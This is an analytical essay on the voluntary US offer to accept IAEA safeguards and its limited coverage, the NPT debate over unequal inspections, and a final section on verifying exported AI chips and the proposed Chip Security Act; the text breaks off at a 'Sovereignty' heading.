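The Additional Protocol extended the American offer to a new kind of inspection. After the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA learned that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme. Ordinary safeguards concentrated on material that states had declared, so the IAEA's members drew up a model protocol to give inspectors more information and wider access. The IAEA's Board approved it in May 1997.

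Many non-nuclear-weapon states urged the United States to accept the same measures voluntarily. The US government agreed, with a national security exclusion, and signed its own version on 12 June 1998. As in 1967, it wanted to show that the new inspections would not put other countries at a commercial disadvantage.

The protocol requires the United States to tell the IAEA about activities that the 1980 agreement hardly touches, including uranium mining, fuel-cycle research, the manufacture of nuclear equipment, and certain imports and exports. It also lets inspectors visit some of these places. The NRC's *Regulatory Changes to Implement the Additional Protocol to the US/IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008) describes two limits on access:

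- Inspectors can visit all buildings on a site at short notice, but only where the IAEA has selected a facility from the eligible list.
- They can take environmental samples, which may reveal traces of undeclared work, only at locations that the US government has specifically authorised.

The first limit matters a great deal because the IAEA selects so few facilities. The United States can also refuse any access that would expose activities of direct national security significance, or information about them, and it alone decides when this applies. When it allows a visit, it can restrict what inspectors see. According to the NRC, the text of the US Additional Protocol is the same as the model for non-nuclear-weapon states, apart from the security provisions.

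The protocol's main purpose in other countries is to help the IAEA detect secret nuclear activities. It cannot serve this purpose in the United States, which may legally keep weapons work secret from the IAEA. The American protocol can still give inspectors practice, and it requires American companies to do some of the same reporting as their foreign competitors.

The United States took more than ten years to bring the protocol into force, somewhat less than the thirteen years between Johnson's speech and the original agreement. The Senate consented in March 2004, and Congress passed the necessary legislation in December 2006. Federal agencies then had to write regulations, and the protocol took effect in 2009.

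By 2020 the NRC had submitted several hundred entries for the American declarations, which required some paperwork from companies. But the NRC's account of the protocol does not give the number of inspection visits, and according to Hiroshima for Peace, a Japanese disarmament website, the IAEA does not publish how many inspections it makes in nuclear-weapon states.

### Present coverage

In December 2020 the United States had close to 300 eligible facilities, and the IAEA was inspecting one of them, a government plutonium store called the K-Area vault at Savannah River. It was not inspecting any facility licensed by the NRC and, judging by the NRC's figures, had probably not done so since 2005. According to the NRC's question-and-answer page on IAEA safeguards, the IAEA had selected about 20 American facilities for inspection since 1980.

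The total of nearly 300 makes the American industry look larger than it is. The NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* (2018) lists the 249 eligible facilities outside the Department of Energy:

| Type of facility | Entries |
|---|---|
| Power reactors, operating or closed | 113 |
| Power reactors under construction or planned | 12 |
| Research and test reactors | 30 |
| Spent-fuel stores | 75 |
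| Conversion, fuel and enrichment plants | 8 |
| Other | 11 |

Fourteen of the 113 power reactors had closed, and only two of the twelve unfinished ones were under construction. Some of the research reactors are tiny, such as a five-watt one at Idaho State University. The Yankee station, which the United States opened to inspectors in 1964, is on the list only as a store for spent fuel.

The eight conversion, fuel and enrichment plants mattered most to foreign competitors, and only five of them were operating. Four of the five were sending the IAEA accounts under the protocol to the 1980 agreement:

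- Framatome's fuel plant in Richland, Washington
- Westinghouse's fuel plant in Columbia, South Carolina
- Global Nuclear Fuel's plant in Wilmington, North Carolina
- URENCO's enrichment plant in Eunice, New Mexico

These four facilities were all the operating plants on the list that made power-reactor fuel, plus the only commercial enrichment plant. They were a very small share of the whole list but a large part of the industry in which American companies competed abroad. However, none of the four had routine inspections in 2020, not even URENCO's plant, which uses centrifuges as Portsmouth did.

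The numbers changed little over the next few years. The NRC's *2022 Part 75 Final Supporting Statement* (2022) lists 244 eligible licensees. The IAEA had chosen four of them, and the NRC expected it to choose one more. In 2022 the only American facility under IAEA safeguards was still a storage site.

The other nuclear-weapon states had more varied coverage. Hiroshima for Peace lists the facilities under safeguards in 2022, and von Baeckmann lists those the IAEA inspected in 1986.

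| State | 1986 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Two power reactors, one fuel plant | One storage facility |
| Britain | Enrichment plant, spent-fuel pond, plutonium store | Enrichment plant, two storage facilities |
| France | Spent-fuel pond | Fuel plant, reprocessing plant, enrichment plant |
| Soviet Union, later Russia | Power reactor, research reactor | One storage facility |
| China | No agreement yet | Power reactor, enrichment plant |

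The total hardly changed, from nine facilities in four countries to ten in five. But in 1986 all three American facilities were commercial plants, and by 2022 the only American one was a storage facility. Some inspections in the other countries also had little to do with voluntary offers. Hibbs reports that Russia required safeguards at an enrichment plant it supplied to China, and that some commercial contracts required them for plutonium in Britain and France.

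In 2025 the NRC estimated that about ten organisations a year would have to report or keep records under its IAEA safeguards rules, according to PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended*. This would take 3,234 hours in total, or about 320 each. The rules also cover the Additional Protocol and a separate agreement for American territories in the Caribbean, so the estimate does not mean the IAEA had selected ten plants.

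The IAEA still applies safeguards in the United States, and in 2024 it did so at selected facilities in all five nuclear-weapon states. For 2023, the IAEA (2024) found no sign that any of the five had withdrawn safeguarded material without declaring it. That finding covers only material at the selected facilities, which in the United States probably still made up very little of the civil industry.

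### What the United States has removed from the list

By 2008 the United States had made more than 300 facilities eligible for IAEA safeguards, and about 265 were still on the list, so it had removed at least 35 or so. The best-documented removal is that of the Portsmouth plant, which had already closed.

Eleven planned power reactors that were in the 2016 edition of the NRC's *U.S. Facilities Eligible for IAEA Safeguards* were gone from the list by 2018, including two in Levy County, Florida, and two at the South Texas Project. None was under construction, so removing them did not reduce what inspectors could visit. The Lynchburg plant that held the uranium from Kazakhstan is also missing from the 2018 list. The United States probably removed it after the IAEA finished its work there, though the list includes no explanation.

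None of these cases looks like an attempt to escape inspection. The United States has had little reason to try, because the IAEA has inspected so few plants and selected most of the recent ones at American expense.

### Reactors that make tritium for weapons

The two reactors at Watts Bar, Tennessee, would be obvious candidates for removal. They belong to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a government-owned utility, and produce both electricity and tritium for American nuclear weapons. All American warheads need tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, to work as designed. About 5.5 per cent of the tritium decays each year, so the United States has to keep replacing it.

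The government closed its last military reactor for making tritium in 1988 and began using Watts Bar instead in 2004, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. TVA puts rods containing lithium in the reactor, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium. The Department of Energy extracts the gas at Savannah River.

Both Watts Bar reactors are on the 2016 and 2018 lists, even though making an essential ingredient of nuclear weapons would seem to fall under the national security exclusion.

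Before tritium production began, the Department of Energy reported in a 1998 review that the IAEA saw no "legal impediment" to making tritium in an eligible reactor. IAEA safeguards cover uranium and plutonium, not tritium. Since 1983, US law has banned the use of plutonium from commercial reactors in nuclear explosives, but the ban does not apply to tritium.

The review recommended that any commercial reactor that made tritium stay on the list. IAEA inspectors could then confirm that its uranium and plutonium were not going into weapons. Officials also worried about mixing civil and military work, and they thought eligibility for inspection would help ease this concern.

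This argument is weaker in practice, because the reactors' eligibility gave no assurance about their fuel unless inspectors came, and in both 1998 and 2020 the IAEA was inspecting no American power reactors. The review also acknowledged a "rule that limits the list to non-defense facilities" when it discussed using a government test reactor to make tritium. It said the government could either remove that reactor from the list or keep it there as a unique exception.

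Watts Bar's military role has since grown. In September 2023 the government decided to produce tritium only at Watts Bar and not to expand production to the Tennessee Valley Authority's (TVA's) Sequoyah reactors, according to SRS Watch, a group that monitors Savannah River. TVA's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium* (2024) records its decision that year to put more of the special rods in the Watts Bar reactors.

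The United States did exclude another part of the tritium programme. The 2018 list includes Westinghouse's fuel plant in South Carolina, except for the areas involved in supplying the tritium rods. The IAEA could choose to inspect the fuel in the reactors that make tritium, but it could not enter those areas of the plant.

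## Whether the offer answered the charge of discrimination

When Johnson announced the offer, he said that the United States was "not asking any country to accept safeguards that we are unwilling to accept ourselves". Listeners could take this as a promise of equality in the legal duty to accept inspections, in the burden on companies, or in the assurance that the IAEA could give other countries about weapons. The offer met these three standards to very different degrees, and much of the disagreement over whether it was substantive or symbolic comes from people applying different ones.

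### The legal duty

The offer failed by this standard because inspections remained compulsory only for the non-nuclear-weapon states, while the United States could withdraw plants and material from its agreement or leave it. Soviet opposition had already ruled out equal duties, and Brandt had dropped the demand for them before Johnson announced the offer.

Many developing countries still make that demand. In *Safeguards* (2025), a working paper for the 2026 conference to review the treaty, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties called on the nuclear-weapon states to accept comprehensive (or "full-scope") safeguards. The group also insisted that voluntary undertakings "shall not be turned into legal safeguards obligations". It was probably resisting pressure to treat the Additional Protocol as compulsory, but a nuclear-weapon state could use the same principle to defend its voluntary offer.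 The group can reply that its members already accept comprehensive safeguards as a duty, and that the nuclear-weapon states should accept at least the same duty.

### The burden on companies

By 1967 the industrial states were mostly asking for an equal burden. The offer came closest to answering the charge of discrimination on this point, because an American fuel manufacturer under inspection faced the same procedures as a West German one.

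But the IAEA rotated its inspections among about five American fuel factories, so each had inspectors for about a fifth of the time, while their West German competitor had them all the time. After the rotation ended, the American factories were hardly inspected at all.

It is hard to tell whether any company lost business because of this inequality. Neither von Baeckmann nor Hibbs gives an example of one that lost an order because it had inspectors and an American rival did not. Japan no longer seems to give the complaint priority. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of a safeguards session at the 2026 review conference, the Japanese delegate spoke about North Korea, export controls and the Additional Protocol, but not about inspections in the nuclear-weapon states. Japan may have found inspections less burdensome than it feared in 1967. It may also have stopped expecting the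 nuclear-weapon states to accept more of them.

Openness to inspectors can create military risks as well as commercial ones. Von Baeckmann noted in 1988 that some IAEA members had begun to worry about espionage by people planning a terrorist or military attack on a nuclear plant. Israel and the United States struck Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025, and further strikes followed in 2026, as Rauf (2026) recounts in *The Bomb Wins Again*. Those facilities were under comprehensive safeguards. Whether or not inspectors' information played any part in the strikes, more inspections in the United States would not reassure a government that now worries about disclosing the layout of its plants.

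### Assurance about weapons

The IAEA can conclude that all nuclear material in a non-nuclear-weapon state remains in peaceful use if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. It could not draw that conclusion about the United States from inspections of civilian plants, however extensive.

Von Baeckmann conceded most of the case for calling the offer symbolic. He admitted that inspections in the nuclear-weapon states make no direct contribution to non-proliferation and give assurance about only a small fraction of the nuclear material there. He also wrote that a government can remove even this material from safeguards "by simple notification". This right of withdrawal is the most damaging point, because a larger budget could have let the IAEA cover more material but could not have guaranteed that the material would still be in civil use the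 following year.

### Von Baeckmann's defence

Von Baeckmann still thought the inspections were worthwhile. He had reason to put the case strongly, because he advised the head of the IAEA's safeguards department and was writing in the agency's own bulletin when there was talk of cutting the inspections.

He mainly claims that the offers, and the inspections that followed, gave some countries an additional incentive to accept safeguards. His only example is West Germany's 1969 declaration, which praised the offer but did not make ratification depend on it. There is even less evidence that the inspections had any such effect. Von Baeckmann reports that efforts to bring the remaining non-nuclear-weapon states under full safeguards had stagnated over the previous ten years, the same decade in which the British, American, French and Soviet agreements all took effect. If inspections in the United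 States persuaded any hesitant government, the effect was too small to prevent the stagnation.

He also lists some practical benefits. If an American plant sends uranium to Japan, for example, inspectors with access to both ends can check that the two sets of accounts agree. A country might also reasonably object to American inspectors if the United States admitted none from abroad.

His argument about familiarity has held up better. He wrote that the inspections had improved the nuclear-weapon states' understanding of safeguards and "opened an avenue" for international verification on their territory. The inspections of surplus weapons material that began six years later relied on the 1980 agreement and would have taken longer to arrange without it.

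Von Baeckmann argued that inspections in the nuclear-weapon states helped to maintain confidence in the promises made when the treaty was launched, whatever happened to arms control. Read literally, Johnson's promise was to permit safeguards, and the United States has kept it. Governments that expected inspectors in American factories got much less, but they share the responsibility because the IAEA's members decide how much the agency can spend.

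### Why coverage stayed small

According to Hibbs, coverage is low mainly because safeguards cost money and inspecting one more plant in a nuclear-weapon state would usually add little or nothing to non-proliferation.

Suppose a nuclear-weapon state has ten civil plants that could supply material for weapons, and the IAEA inspects nine. The government could still use the tenth or, more simply, its military plants. Inspecting the other nine would therefore cost the IAEA money but give almost no assurance about the state's weapons programme. Hibbs thinks inspecting every civil plant would be more valuable, because the IAEA could then confirm that civil material was not going to military use. If the IAEA cannot afford to inspect them all, it has little reason to pay for inspecting only half.

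This reasoning applies to assurance about weapons but not to the burden on companies. Inspecting a second American fuel factory would have made competition a little more equal even if a third stayed closed to inspectors. Hibbs's account convincingly explains the IAEA's choices, but it also implies that no government valued commercial equality enough to pay for it. The IAEA was willing to add inspections if a member paid, but Hibbs gives no example of a government paying for them at an American fuel factory.

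Estimates of the cost of full coverage have all been high, although they measure different things.

| Date of estimate | What inspectors would cover | Estimated yearly cost or effort |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | All eligible plants in the United States and Britain | About equal to the IAEA's safeguards budget |
| Soon after 1993 | All civil nuclear activities in the five nuclear-weapon states | More than twice the safeguards budget |
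| 1996 | All nuclear material at about 875 locations in those five states, India, Pakistan and Israel | 35,000 inspector-days, when the IAEA needed 8,200 for its existing work |
| 2013 | A ban on producing material for weapons | About three times the safeguards budget |

The early estimate comes from the State Department, and Hibbs reports the other three. The IAEA calculated one internally after 1993, and Brookhaven National Laboratory made the 1996 estimate. The 2013 figure, which Hibbs put at perhaps more than $300 million a year, is only what people in Vienna were saying at the time.

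The IAEA's spending on safeguards would have at least roughly tripled if it had inspected all civil activities in the five states in addition to its existing work, according to the calculation made after 1993. Brookhaven's figure was more than four times the existing effort, but it included three countries outside the treaty. Hibbs thought newer and cheaper methods might lower future estimates.

The IAEA's members also disagreed about who should pay. At a meeting in June 2013, the 35 governments on the agency's Board failed to approve a budget for the following year. The IAEA was relying more and more on voluntary payments from the United States and a few other advanced countries, and one governor said this challenged its impartiality and independence. Hibbs suggested that the agency consider charging each state according to the work needed to verify its activities. The United States would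 then pay for inspections on its own territory, but some developing countries would also pay more, because their inspections already cost more than their entire contribution to the IAEA. In its 2025 paper on safeguards, the non-aligned group asked the agency to respect the existing differences in what members pay. The group has called for full inspections in the nuclear-weapon states, but that paper contains no plan for funding them.

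Money was one obstacle, and another was that some governments, particularly Russia's, feared safeguards reforms would extend the IAEA's authority in states without comprehensive agreements, including the nuclear-weapon states.

### What a production ban would change

Inspections would be worth much more if the nuclear-weapon states agreed to stop producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. In 1993 President Clinton proposed a treaty of this kind, usually called a fissile material cut-off treaty.

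The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prohibit the United States from producing weapons-grade uranium, so an inspector who found some at an American enrichment plant would not have discovered a breach. If production were banned, the same discovery could be evidence of a violation.

A ban would also make civil plants more important to inspectors. A government with military production plants does not need to take fuel from a power station. Once it had closed those plants, its civil enrichment and reprocessing plants would be the most obvious source of new weapons material. Inspectors would have to cover all of them, check that the military plants stayed closed and look for secret ones. The United States could hardly keep its right to withdraw civil material for weapons. Hibbs calls the value of safeguards under such a ban "indisputable".

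Von Baeckmann pointed out that, under agreements to reduce nuclear arsenals, inspectors could also ensure that material released from weapons for civil use never returned to weapons. Neither measure would give the IAEA the same assurance about the United States as about Japan, because the United States would still have nuclear weapons. But inspections at American civil plants would let other countries learn something about the American weapons programme, which they cannot do now.

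Hibbs wrote in 2013 that support for negotiating a ban had been growing, but there is still no treaty. UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office, lists a European Union paper on moving towards a ban, submitted in February 2026, among the papers for that year's review conference.

### The complaint since 1985

The treaty's members meet about every five years to review it, and unequal inspections have come up regularly since the 1980s. In 1985 they welcomed the safeguards agreements that four of the five nuclear-weapon states had made. They also endorsed the principle that safeguards should apply to all peaceful nuclear activities in all states, and recommended further study of whether inspecting more civil plants in the nuclear-weapon states would be economic and practical.

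Twenty-five years later, the 2010 review conference went slightly further. In Action 30 of its final document, it called for safeguards to be applied more widely to peaceful plants in the nuclear-weapon states, but only under the existing voluntary agreements, "in the most economic and practical way possible" and taking account of the IAEA's resources. Hibbs points out that the conference adopted the document by consensus, so the nuclear-weapon states had to accept its wording. He does not think the references to resources and voluntary agreements were accidental.

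Action 30 also said that comprehensive safeguards and additional protocols should apply to every state "once the complete elimination of nuclear weapons has been achieved". The nuclear-weapon states thus accepted equal legal duties in principle, but only once none of them had nuclear weapons. Action 30 had little visible effect in the United States, where the IAEA was inspecting only one facility ten years later.

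At the IAEA Board's June 2013 meeting, a few states raised the matter again while discussing the agency's report on its 2012 safeguards work. One governor cited Action 30 and urged all five nuclear-weapon states to widen their offers, especially to enrichment and reprocessing plants. These plants are among the most expensive to inspect, and the Board focused mostly on the shortage of money that month.

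The complaint came up again at the 2026 review conference, which met in New York from 27 April to 22 May. Egypt, speaking for the Arab Group, asked for a new paragraph in the draft final document that would recall the wider application of safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states under their voluntary offers. This was little more than a reminder of what the members had agreed in 2010. The group did not want the document to put all the emphasis on states without nuclear weapons. Brazil, which had not mentioned inspections among its five objections to the treaty in 1968, supported the proposal.

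The conference ended without agreement. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, said he had put forward four versions of the document, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) quotes him as calling a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed, so Action 30 remains the latest text on the subject that a review conference has adopted. The members do not seem to have come closer since. Six months after the conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and the peaceful use of nuclear energy.

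### Inspection or disarmament

Hibbs concluded in 2013 that developing countries and most states without nuclear weapons cared far more about disarmament than about unequal inspections. He doubted that more inspections in the nuclear-weapon states would win over the countries withholding support for a ban on nuclear tests or on producing weapons material.

The events of 2026 mostly support him. Article VI of the treaty commits all parties to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two*, the Arms Control Association's report on the second week of the conference, found that most states praised what the first draft said about IAEA safeguards. Many states without nuclear weapons wanted stronger and more specific commitments on disarmament. Rauf, a severe critic of the nuclear-weapon states, likewise blames the failure on their refusal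 to disarm. He quotes the American closing statement that the treaty was "not the nuclear disarmament treaty".

Safeguards caused a serious dispute on the last day, but it was about inspecting a country without nuclear weapons. The United States insisted that the document mention Iran's failure to comply with its safeguards obligations, and Iran objected. According to Elbahtimy's *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* (2026), this became the main source of friction in the final hours.

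Critics also sought to hold the nuclear-weapon states to account by means other than inspection. Ireland, New Zealand and Switzerland submitted a paper on national reports by those states, particularly about disarmament. The draft of 21 May, which Elbahtimy analysed in *One Day To Go* (2026), would have given each of the five states a public session at review conferences to answer questions about its report. Rauf writes that the final version made these discussions private. Public sessions would have cost far less than inspecting hundreds of power stations and would have addressed more directly what most critics wanted to know.

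The non-aligned states do not treat inspection and disarmament as separate subjects. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties, in *Verification* (2025), said what full safeguards in the nuclear-weapon states should achieve:

- ensure that those states do not help others to acquire nuclear weapons
- provide baseline data for disarmament and stop further transfers of civil material to weapons
- enforce a ban on nuclear assistance to countries outside the treaty

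None of these aims concerns commercial competition. Baseline data would show how much material a country had before it began to disarm, so inspectors could later tell whether any was missing. The group also wanted the nuclear-weapon states to declare all their weapons-grade material to the IAEA and place it under international supervision. Johnson's offer left out the weapons programme, so it could not have satisfied these demands even if the IAEA had inspected every eligible American plant.

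What governments emphasise at a conference is imperfect evidence of what they want most. Some may say little about inspections because they have no hope of getting them. Others may have little interest in sending inspectors to the United States, but point out how few there are as an argument against accepting more at home. In the same speech in which it asked for the paragraph on voluntary offers, the Arab Group also asked for wording to protect each state's freedom to decide whether to conclude an Additional Protocol.

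## What AI chip exporters ask of buyers, and the objections

The United States now also wants to check AI chips after they are exported. Companies train and run advanced AI models on these specialised processors, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which they install by the thousand in data centres. The American company Nvidia designs many of the best. The US government bars the sale of the most powerful chips to China and licenses some weaker ones case by case, partly to keep them from the Chinese military. But a licence controls only the sale, and the buyer can later resell the chip or ship it elsewhere.

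### Smuggling and a small export bureau

Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes the usual smuggling route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in a third country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000. The Financial Times found that Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had reached China in three months through Southeast Asian ports. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said there was no evidence of diversion.

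CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that campaigns for chip tracking, estimates in *The Chip Security Act* that 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, were smuggled in 2024. Any such figure is uncertain, because successful smugglers leave few records. Court cases give firmer evidence on a smaller scale. In March 2026 US prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). A week later the Justice Department accused two Americans and a Chinese national of plotting to send 600 restricted chips to China, according to Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act*.

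The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has too few people and too little money to track chips around the world. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, also blames outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks this would still leave a gap. Avellar therefore favours checks that exporters or private auditors could carry out without many more government staff. The bureau does not yet have a system for accrediting such auditors.

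### Audits, attestations and timed signals

In the simplest check, an auditor visits the data centre named in the export licence and compares the chips in the racks with the exporter's records, much as an IAEA inspector counts fuel assemblies. Avellar considers visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk sales. A video tour directed by the auditor costs less, but a dishonest operator could stage it or use AI to fake the footage.

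Visits have weaknesses too. In one American smuggling case, the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse, so auditors have to confirm that each chip is genuine as well as count boxes. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that "periodic" audits would let a company move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived, and wants random or very short-notice visits like those in nuclear inspections. Many nuclear inspections are announced too, but the IAEA's seals and cameras keep a record between visits, and periodic chip audits would have no such record.

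With an attestation, the company that runs the data centre certifies at intervals that it can account for all its chips, instead of hosting a visit. This suits a large American cloud company that owns and operates its equipment abroad, because it has a reputation to protect and answers to its home government. An attestation from a shell company that is about to disappear would give little assurance.

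Location verification by timed signals uses the fact that nothing travels faster than light. Modern GPUs can prove their identity cryptographically, using a secret key stored inside the chip. The check works as follows:

1. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message.
2. The chip replies with proof of its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took and calculates the farthest the chip could be.

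The calculation is:

maximum distance = speed of light × reply time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur sends a signal to a chip and gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. Light covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to reply.

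A quick reply shows that the chip is near the server, provided that the chip's key is still secret, but a slow reply does not show that it is far away, because a busy network or an indirect cable route can also cause delay. Locating a chip precisely therefore requires a nearby server. CAIS Action Fund says the method can place a chip within about 50 miles (80 kilometres). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not to detect a move to another company's data centre across town.

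Satellite positioning would be more precise outdoors, but its signals do not get through data centre walls and are easy to fake. Timed signals cannot track a chip that is switched off in a crate or a warehouse, which is a serious limit because much of the smuggling happens in transit. A chip that never responds may be in storage, broken, on an isolated network or in China. Avellar suggests using timed signals as a first screen and sending auditors, in person or by video, when something looks wrong.

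None of these checks shows what a chip is computing. To address this, Avellar proposes comparing the customer's declared purpose with company records and other public information. This might expose a property firm that claims to be training language models, but it would not reveal what a genuine AI company does with its chips or who rents time on them.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced a bill in May 2025 to make location checks compulsory. The bill, U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require them on advanced chips before export. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced a companion bill in the House a week later, with sponsors from both parties. Later drafts, beginning with U.S. Congress' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) that July, gave the industry more time and choice.

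| Version | Deadline for checks | Checks accepted | Reports of diversion or tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate bill, May 2025 | 180 days | Location verification, method left open | Compulsory |
| House draft, July 2025 | One year | Audits, company certifications, timed signals or another approved method | Compulsory |
| House committee text, March 2026 | One year | Much the same | Compulsory |
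| Proposed House amendment, June 2026 | One year, subject to Commerce's own recommendations | Much the same | Optional |

The most detailed version is U.S. Congress' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Huizenga offered in June for the House's annual defence bill. Commerce would first study the possible checks and report to Congress within 210 days, then propose rules within 270 days and finish them within a year. It could later require stronger checks, but Rehman calculates that these might not come until about four years after the law took effect.

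The amendment covers chips designed or marketed for data centres, but not ordinary central processors or most network chips. The obligations fall mainly on companies that design and export the chips. Manufacturers that only make chips to another company's design are exempt. But Commerce could demand information from almost anyone who handles an exported chip, including the distributor and the people guarding it.

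A chip needs a security check only if someone exports it, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a foreign country. All the versions since May 2025 have this limit, and the June amendment adds that nothing in it directs Commerce to apply the rules to "any covered integrated circuit products in the United States". A data centre in Ohio could run the same Nvidia chips as one in Malaysia without any check under the Act. If the Ohio company sold its chips to a Malaysian buyer, the duty to check would begin with the export. Chips exported to an American company's own data centre in Malaysia would also need checks.

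This limit also leaves a practical gap, because a smuggler could buy chips inside the United States, where nobody has to check them, and ship them out illegally. The Act would make exporting unchecked chips a further offence, but the smuggler would already be breaking the law.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act* gives the vote as 42–0, while Bloomberg Government reported a voice vote. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not reach the Chinese military.

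Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the Senate's managers planned to include it with two other measures, one restricting chip sales to China and the other restricting sales of chipmaking equipment (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, called for all three chip measures to pass (IANS, *US senators push tougher China AI chip curbs*, 2026).

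Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, was the last senior lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. He signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that House and Senate leaders had agreed to include all three measures and might release the combined text within days. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law, and its final wording could still differ from the June amendment.

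### Cost and feasibility

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, has opposed the bill throughout. In July 2025 it joined other trade groups in a letter calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asking for a full technical review first. In March 2026 it called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The known costs of timed signals are small. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the software update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers. The servers would therefore cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. That is a tiny fraction of the value of the chips smuggled in 2024, even if CAIS Action Fund's estimate of that value is several times too high. These figures exclude what companies would spend investigating false alarms, and the much higher cost of audits.

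There is also good evidence that the method works on a small scale. Researchers have demonstrated it on Nvidia's H100 chips, and Google reportedly tracks its own AI chips in a similar way (The Decoder, *Lawmakers in the US support mandatory tracking of AI chip exports*). Independent experts told Reuters in May 2025 that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that helps customers monitor their chips and could indicate which country the chips are in.

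Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill and a former physicist who has designed chips, says Nvidia went further in private. He told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that the company's representatives responded to the technical proposals with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when asked to confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with Nvidia's own product and its statement, quoted by CAIS Action Fund, that software-based location checks are "technically feasible to develop".

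The industry's concern about scale is still reasonable, because a successful demonstration does not show how many false alarms hundreds of thousands of chips on unreliable networks would produce. CAIS Action Fund replies that companies cannot oppose deployment and then complain that nobody has deployed the method. The June amendment addresses much of the industry's concern, since Commerce would have to study feasibility first and could require checks only in line with its findings. Data centres with no outside network connection could use audits or attestations instead.

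### Secrecy and hidden access

After American lawmakers proposed chip tracking, the Chinese authorities publicly questioned the security of Nvidia's processors. They feared the chips might contain a "backdoor" for reading data or a "kill switch" for turning them off remotely. The bill would directly affect China because its requirement to check exported chips has no exception for those the US government allows China to buy. In July 2026, when the Senate moved to add the chip measures to the defence bill, the Chinese government condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

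Nvidia answered the Chinese authorities by saying that its chips had no kill switches or backdoors and that both were bad ideas. It worries that if the bill passes, overseas customers will see little difference between a location check and a backdoor, and will buy from someone else. The Semiconductor Industry Association similarly argued in June 2026 that rushing to require unproven features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies", as *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported. Some companies signed a letter backing the bill, although one of them, GeoComply, sells location checks and could gain from a mandate.

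The technical reply to the fear of backdoors is strong. A timed signal measures distance without access to the customer's data or models, and the chip would keep working wherever it went. CAIS Action Fund adds that Nvidia's customers already collect more revealing information from their chips, such as power use and temperature.

But supporters overstate the legal protection. The June amendment says only that nothing in it directs Commerce to require kill switches, and it leaves Commerce's other powers over exports untouched. Yet CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, and CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* also describes the draft as prohibiting features that disable a chip. CAIS Action Fund also says that location data would stay with companies unless there was a problem, but this is doubtful because Commerce could keep a record of the location and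 user of every exported chip.

Foreign buyers also have reason to worry that, even if they accept today's location check, the next software update would do more. The original bill told Commerce to study ways of checking what chips compute and of changing how smuggled chips work. Later drafts dropped both, but Foster said in November that he would propose a stricter law in 2027, under which a chip would need a verified licence before it could connect. That would be close to the remote control that China says it fears.

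### Sovereignty

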